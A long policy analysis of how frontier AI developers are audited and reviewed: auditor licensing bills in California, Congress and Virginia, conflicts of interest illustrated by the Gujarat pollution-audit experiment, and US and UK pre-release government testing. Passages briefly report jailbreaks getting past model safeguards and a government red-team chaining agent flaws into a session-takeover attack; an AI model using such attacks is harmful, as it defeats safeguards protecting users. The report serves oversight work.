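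The definition of a covered audit could also leave out some of the most difficult work. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so a review of whether a company did so would probably count. But California might not require registration from a virologist who tests what a model knows, or from an organization like METR when it judges a company's argument about risk. The state could then regulate the people who check dates and records more closely than those who decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

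The registry may be expensive for small organizations. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the program. If that estimate still held and 50 auditors covered all of it, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a small group of biologists might not.

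### Licensing auditors in Washington

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, would have put the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of licensing auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check twice a year whether they followed the law and whether their safety frameworks and practices were adequate.

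These requirements would have expired after three years, so an organization deciding whether to hire expensive experts and build secure testing facilities would have had little assurance that its market would last.

In July the two sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), moves licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with expert panels to advise on individual risks. It also separates two jobs that the draft had combined:

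- **Compliance.** A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no license.
- **Adequacy.** A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed IVO. The IVO reports at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough.

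It makes sense to license the people who judge adequacy, because their work depends most on expertise. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO would therefore need expertise in economics and forecasting as well as biology and computer security.

The conditions for a license are so strict that there might be no licensed IVOs. The Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. METR has examined frontier developers more closely than almost anyone, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, so an honest applicant might be unable to promise more. The largest developers get at least a year to hire an IVO, but that year starts only when the Under Secretary licenses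 one that can take on work, so no developer has to hire an IVO if nobody qualifies.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, likes the FRONTIER Act because licensed organizations would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke an organization's license if its work failed in practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law.

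The threat of losing a license is useful, but catastrophes are too rare to show quickly which auditors are bad. A careless IVO that misses problems creating a 2% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without one. Regulators would have to judge it by near misses instead. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control of a model even when nobody is hurt, which California's SB 53 doesn't require.

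The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House sent it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

In April, Virginia's governor signed HB 797 and its Senate counterpart, which only require a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and report by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission has to examine licensing only if it first recommends such a framework. The original bill would have let IVOs apply for a state license (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a supporter, called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation, which might suggest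 that the law does more than require a study.

| | Who approves auditors | Must frontier developers hire one? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | No, but anyone who conducts a covered audit must register | Law, with registration starting in January 2029 |
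| Draft Great American AI Act | CAISI's director licenses IVOs | Yes, if large | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs | Yes, if very large | Not law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | No | Law, but requires only a study |

### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) opposed SB 813 in a letter of August 25. BSA is a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. Legislators amended the bill once more before passing it, but BSA's four main objections still apply to the final law.

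BSA thinks California is acting too early and should decide which uses of AI need an outside audit, and what the auditor should measure, before it starts approving auditors. Otherwise, officials could give an advantage to methods that turn out to be poor.

But other industry groups had used the lack of recognized auditors as an argument against audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of large developers, but legislators dropped the requirement. Legislators could never begin if they had to wait for auditors before requiring audits, and for required audits before approving auditors. Approving auditors first seems safer, since bad approval criteria are easier to fix while audits are voluntary.

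Companies also need auditors now. The White House accord already calls for independent auditors, and Illinois will require audits from January 2028. The accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications, as the audit firm Schellman has pointed out. Schellman sells such audits and could benefit from a rule that favors established firms.

SB 813's supporters made most of their arguments before BSA sent its letter. The Alliance for Secure AI told legislators that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this was becoming harder to defend as the systems improved. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology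 took a more modest view, telling CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step and that safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to apply.

**The law sets few qualifications for auditors.** As BSA notes, it doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods, although the agency could add any of these requirements by 2028. McNerney's office says the agency will create requirements to ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise and credible methods, but nobody can judge whether they will do so until the agency writes them.

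A strict experience requirement could leave the state with almost no auditors besides METR. Proficiency tests would be fairer to newcomers, since a team that has never had a well-known client could still show that it finds problems planted for the test.

**California's rules could diverge from international standards.** BSA would rather build on the existing system of accreditors and certifiers than have each state create its own. TechNet made a similar complaint, citing separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Auditors that had to satisfy several states could spend a lot of time on paperwork that doesn't improve their audits.

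SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable" and to let companies reuse suitable audits. California could go further and adopt the established rules on independence, record-keeping and complaints almost unchanged. BSA notes that one international committee has published more than 20 AI-related standards, but there are few existing standards for dangerous-capability tests.

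Audits may not stay voluntary in practice if courts treat them as relevant, because developers may buy them mainly to protect themselves legally. BSA asked legislators to specify that the lack of an audit couldn't by itself establish negligence. The final law rules out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard, but doesn't mention companies that skip an audit. A lawyer could therefore ask a developer why it didn't commission an audit when its competitors did.

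BSA is probably right about the pressure to buy audits. Whether that is a drawback depends on how good the audits are, because pressure to buy useful ones would make a voluntary law more effective. BSA would instead have companies run risk-management programs and assess the impact of their own systems, which is worthwhile but leaves each company checking itself.

OpenAI's own statement was more supportive than BSA's letter. CIO Dive reports that on the day Newsom signed the laws, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer the federal government to require assessments.

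### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Under early versions of SB 813, a developer that accepted outside scrutiny would become harder to sue. If certification is voluntary, some such reward may be necessary, because a developer that fails gets bad publicity it could usually have avoided by not applying. Legal protection appeals to legislators because it costs the state almost nothing and is most valuable to the developers that face the largest claims.

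A reward large enough to attract developers can also make them less careful. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident for which it would owe $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A $5 million certificate that completely protects the developer from such claims is well worth buying. If the certificate reduces the expected cost by only a tenth, it saves $1 million and isn't worth buying for that protection alone.

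Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of an accident by spending $2 million on an extra safeguard that the certifier doesn't check. The safeguard would save the developer $5 million in expected damages without legal protection, a good financial reason to install it, but nothing with complete protection. The developer might still install it to protect its reputation or because its staff care about safety, but the law would have removed one of the main incentives.

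Complete protection would work best if certifiers could check every important safeguard, which they currently can't. It would also make lax approval of certifiers more harmful, because a certificate from an incompetent body would protect the developer as much as one from an excellent body. The people harmed would bear the losses. Under the first AI version of SB 813, they could have lost their case even if they proved the developer had been careless.

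Legislators could offer a more limited reward by protecting a developer only for the risks the auditor examined, and only if the developer had disclosed everything relevant, fixed the problems the auditor found and not substantially changed the model since the audit. They could also limit the protection to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, so that injured people could still recover their losses. Each limit makes the reward fairer but less valuable to developers, so fewer would volunteer.

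California's final rule is close to what ARI wants at the federal level. It gives developers a fairly weak reason to seek an audit, but for now that is better than offering strong protection based on the work of auditors whose competence nobody has tested. If California later finds a reliable way to test auditors, the argument for limited protection will be stronger. A direct legal requirement to have an audit would remove the need to offer developers protection in exchange.

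## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Even a highly qualified auditor may go easy on the company that hires it. If the company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor can lose a client by writing a harsh report and may attract others by writing a lenient one. Illinois doesn't let the fee for a frontier AI audit depend on the result, but the auditor still knows that the company chooses again next year. Even without bribes, strict auditors will gradually lose business if companies prefer the auditors who cause them the least trouble.

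An AI auditor also depends on the company for access to its models and records, which can put pressure on the auditor. METR felt this pressure during its Hugging Face inquiry, even though it took no fee from OpenAI, only free credits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the experiment had to hire a private firm to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

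But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire these private auditors. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

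- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

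Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% were.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
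| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

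About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. This result is less certain than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty comparison plants affect it a lot. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. Honest audits therefore gave a strong reason to clean up only to plants far over the limit.

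The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomize them separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can take higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with checks. And if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor won't take them.

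The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Accountants, rating agencies and Boeing

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues note that this put Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped design. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Auditors also face limits on what other services they can sell to the companies they audit. But companies still hire and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require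 them to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended it. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. Audits may well have been worse before 2002, but there are no comparable inspections from that time, so these findings don't show that the reform failed.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and before the 2008 financial crisis the borrower usually paid for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this influenced the ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid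 by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business to lose. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront, but borrowers still paid.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because the people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems. The survey results don't prove that delegation caused the crashes,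 but they show that a formal duty to represent the regulator does little to protect employees from pressure by management. Staff on an AI company's internal safety panel could face the same pressure.

### Where checking seems to work

Some systems work reasonably well even though the client pays. In the EU, manufacturers must hire an accredited outside body to assess high-risk products. Retailers ask for the paperwork, insurers consider it when they price coverage, and officials spot-check products on sale and can order recalls. A testing lab that passes dangerous heaters will probably be found out, because thousands of people use them and some will complain.

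American nuclear operators review each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. The operators fund it jointly, so no plant hires its own inspectors. They also have a good reason to be strict with each other, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The United States hasn't had a comparable reactor accident since, but it is hard to say how much peer review contributed, because the federal regulator also inspects the plants and can revoke their licenses.

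AI companies would find peer review harder to copy. Inspectors from a rival developer would see the secrets the company most wants to protect. They might also be too harsh on a competitor, or too lenient if they expected its staff to inspect their own company next.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, compares seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as health care, chemicals and electricity. Its clearest finding is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. US health officials at first relied mainly on organizations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many of the organizations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for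 their own cybersecurity, and it now requires many of them to have an independent assessment.

Outside checks can also fail. Merchants that take payment cards must pass automated security scans, but researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses got certificates. Reviews can also be understaffed or slow. From 2010 to 2023, the number of federal investigators for health records fell by 30% while complaints and incidents rose. Delays in approving cloud providers led some federal agencies to use uncertified ones.

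Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which system produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the companies are. So their evidence is good support for independent checks but doesn't settle who should pay for them.

They also found that inspectors often help companies fix problems. This sounds like what went wrong at Andersen, except that a government inspector earns nothing extra by giving advice. An AI auditor could reasonably explain a weakness to a developer, but it shouldn't sell the developer the solution and then audit it.

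### The remedies, and which of them AI proposals use

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback | Use in AI proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government or a lottery assigns the auditor | Companies shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may not suit the job | Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave hiring to developers |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Auditors fear losing a client's fees | Somebody has to set the right fee | New York charges large developers for its AI office, but this pays for officials, not auditors |
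| Companies change auditors regularly | Auditors get too close to clients | New auditors have to learn everything again | California's AB 1405 restricts auditors with recent ties to the client, but apparently not how long a firm can keep one |
| A second team repeats part of the audit | Auditors invent or miss things | More people see company secrets | Brundage and colleagues suggest it as a way to inspect auditors |
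| Auditors face lawsuits or lose their license | Auditors are reckless | Small firms may avoid risky clients | California can remove auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke licenses |

Current proposals mostly address the more obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois bans financial ties, and AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations from a group of evaluators that includes METR, rules out fees that depend on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts. These rules are sensible, but they may do little if the company still chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work. In Gujarat, auditors misreported pollution even though the state already had a form of rotation and could ban dishonest firms.

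Anthropic has gone slightly further by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as management, a say in who reviews its Risk Reports. But the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, and it can do little to protect a reviewer from losing work with other developers.

Brundage and colleagues want to see progress by the end of 2026 on new ways of paying auditors. Besides a common fund, they mention payment by insurers or by large business customers. They don't recommend one model, because apart from Gujarat there is little evidence about which works.

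Insurers seem like good candidates to choose and pay the auditor, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they lose only as much as the policy covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. An auditor working for the insurer might therefore examine the risk of ordinary accidents carefully but give too little attention to catastrophes.

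A common fund wouldn't have to be large. If ten developers needed 60 auditors between them, at $500,000 each, the fund would need $30 million a year, an average of $3 million per developer. If each company paid in proportion to its revenue, the smaller ones would pay less than that, which would reduce the worry that audits entrench the largest companies. But whoever runs the fund will come under pressure to keep fees down, and low fees were part of the problem in Gujarat.

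Liability needs more care because an auditor that could lose everything in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look closely, but also a reason to turn down the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors typically have far less money than AI developers or insurers. A small nonprofit couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. It would be more practical to hold auditors liable for false statements and recklessness, and to protect those who follow good practice but miss something. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the report personally is also inexpensive, and there is some evidence from financial auditing that it improves results.

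### How far the comparison with AI holds

There are very few AI companies to audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to the auditor's independence. If ten developers each hired one auditor and all paid the same fee, a firm would have to audit all ten to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. At most one firm could meet either limit from this work alone, and any others would need donations or clients outside frontier AI. The case for a common fund is therefore stronger than in accounting, where losing one client has less effect on a firm's income.

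Audits are also easier to re-check when there are so few companies. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, so it could never repeat every audit. With ten developers, a second team could repeat part of every audit each year.

The shortage of auditors weakens the case for a lottery. The Gujarat experiment had dozens of certified firms available, and more wanted to take part than were needed. If only three organizations can assess a model's biological risks and one of them recently advised the developer, a lottery would choose between two. Assigning auditors could still help, as long as whoever assigns them can consider expertise and conflicts of interest.

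Frequent rotation would be a mistake for now. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in improved a lot over six days at OpenAI, and an auditor that had to leave after a year would take much of its knowledge with it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where auditors have to learn a client's complicated business. A fixed term of several years, which the company can't cut short or renew, would give auditors time to learn without having to please the company.

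The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI audits is in measurement. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, with the same methods. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that compared standards in five other fields, said that AI lacked agreed measures, partly because it changes quickly and people use it in many different ways. Since then, the state laws have narrowed the problem by covering only a few developers and their most severe risks, but there is still no measure, comparable to a pollution reading, of whether a model is safe enough to release.

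How well back-checks would work depends on the type of audit:

- **Compliance audits** are the most similar to Gujarat's. A second team can look at the same test logs and release dates and should reach the same answer about whether the company ran a test on time.
- **Capability tests** are harder to check. A second team can rerun an automated test on the same model with the same settings, but a more skilled team may get a higher score without the first one having been dishonest.
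- **Judgments of adequacy** have no reading to compare with. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

Accuracy bonuses would therefore be risky outside compliance audits. An auditor that earned more for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to guess that team's conclusion and keep quiet about an unusual concern. Such bonuses could be worse than a flat fee. Narayanan and colleagues recommended studying how to choose accreditors that make certifiers judge consistently. Before anyone punishes an auditor for reaching a different conclusion, proficiency tests could show how often good auditors disagree.

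A common fund also wouldn't guarantee auditors access. Gujarat's plants could face closure if they failed to submit an audit, while most deep assessments of AI companies still happen because the company agreed to them. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see what they reasonably need. That right should matter at least as much to their independence as who pays them.

Even honest reports may change little if the company faces no consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer broke its own framework, but the fine for a first violation would be small for a company of its size, and officials would have only the redacted report.

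## How does government review models before release today?

Government testers don't depend on an AI company for their income, and some governments can act on the testers' findings. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all review frontier models in some form, but none has a law requiring companies to wait for approval before releasing one. The American system is the hardest to describe because officials twice kept advanced models from the public in June 2026, just after President Trump had ruled out a licensing requirement.

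### CAISI tests by agreement

The main American testing body is CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026. It can't demand access to an unreleased model, so it signs voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

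CAISI runs its own tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which can do classified work.

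An early case shows that a bad test result could have little effect. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as its safeguards, and found that jailbreaks that were already public usually got past the safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the two governments published their results about four weeks later. The release was defensible because Anthropic didn't think the model was capable enough to need its strictest protections, but the testers would have had no power to stop the release of a more dangerous model either.

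Companies sometimes fix what the testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the agent's session. The product was already on sale, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI can also test a model without the developer's agreement if anyone can download it. For example, in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Such a test can only happen after release, when nobody can recall the model.

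### What the June 2 order created

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a second kind of review. Officials had become worried about hacking after Anthropic revealed in April how good its Mythos model was at cyberattacks. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works roughly like this:

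1. The government builds a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
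4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The definition depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI's agreements can fill some of this gap.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last. A month is probably enough for automated cyber tests, but it is much too short for a laboratory study of whether a model helps people do biological work.

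The order doesn't specify what should happen if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous. It also doesn't mention CAISI, and only requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role.

Trump added a disclaimer that this part of the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that he couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from a new or existing statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found an existing statute it could use against one company.

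### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter giving the order, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly check who was American.

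The government was acting on a report that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Just Security. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that the jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

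Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it didn't follow any formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after the release, when customers were already relying on the models. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over the government's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or hostility to the company.

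Technical review came afterwards. The following Monday, Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, met with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness Amazon's researchers had found (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

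The government got commitments from Anthropic as well as a repaired safeguard. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter of June 30 cites Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

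### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and at the government's request it instead started with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said that it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to get the models to more people.

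Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. It isn't publicly known which tests officials ran in that time, or whether GPT-5.6 changed as a result.

The government's role then seems to have grown. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, to choose who got early access to their most powerful cyber models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organizations would get access to future models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

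### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works on technology policy at a left-leaning think tank, and had set out the full argument in August in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step creates a licensing system, he argues, but the steps add up to one:

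- The Commerce Department showed that it was willing to remove a frontier model from the market.
- Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted an unwelcome request, having seen what happened to Anthropic.
- OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after officials had agreed.
- The government therefore influences what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when everyone else can have it, without a law from Congress that gives it this role.

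Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. He mainly worries that nothing prevents abuse. A president could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

People with different politics have concluded that the government runs an involuntary approval system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, was already describing it that way on June 26, and its author had predicted it when Trump signed the order.

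A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, and the order's disclaimer still stands. The administration has a point legally, because no published rule requires a developer to apply for permission, and the directive to Anthropic restricted access by foreigners, not the release itself. A company that could limit a model to verified Americans might have been able to keep selling it.

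In practice, that option is worth little to a company with customers around the world. Ignoring export controls can also bring criminal penalties, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* says these penalties made the voluntary framework coercive. The best evidence for Conner's view is probably the June 30 letter, because Anthropic got its models back but promised to work with officials on future releases, and the government kept the threat of new controls. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence, since nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if it had refused.

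Calling this "licensing" may be too generous, because a normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The export-control statute exempts most decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that would be slow and difficult while its product was off the market.

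### What remains secret

The order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. The administration finalized it in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When Conner wrote in mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

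The order doesn't show which models are covered, because the NSA sets the threshold using a classified benchmark. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) asks what makes a model covered. A developer can ask the government whether its own model is covered, but researchers and customers can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). These models most need review before release, because their developers can't recall them afterwards. As a voluntary arrangement with American companies, the framework was also never likely to cover Chinese ones.

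*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have seen the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch around them, but a startup might learn them only when officials contact it. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the document.

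Other attempts to see it have also failed. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 asking for information. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

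Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing the test tasks would let developers train models on them, and a precise list of the NSA's concerns could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the review procedure, so the government could publish which office decides, how long it has, what it can ask a company to do and how the company can object.

### The UK tests more but can't compel anyone

AISI, the UK's testing body, is part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and it has no legal power to stop a launch. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which is therefore roughly $80 million.

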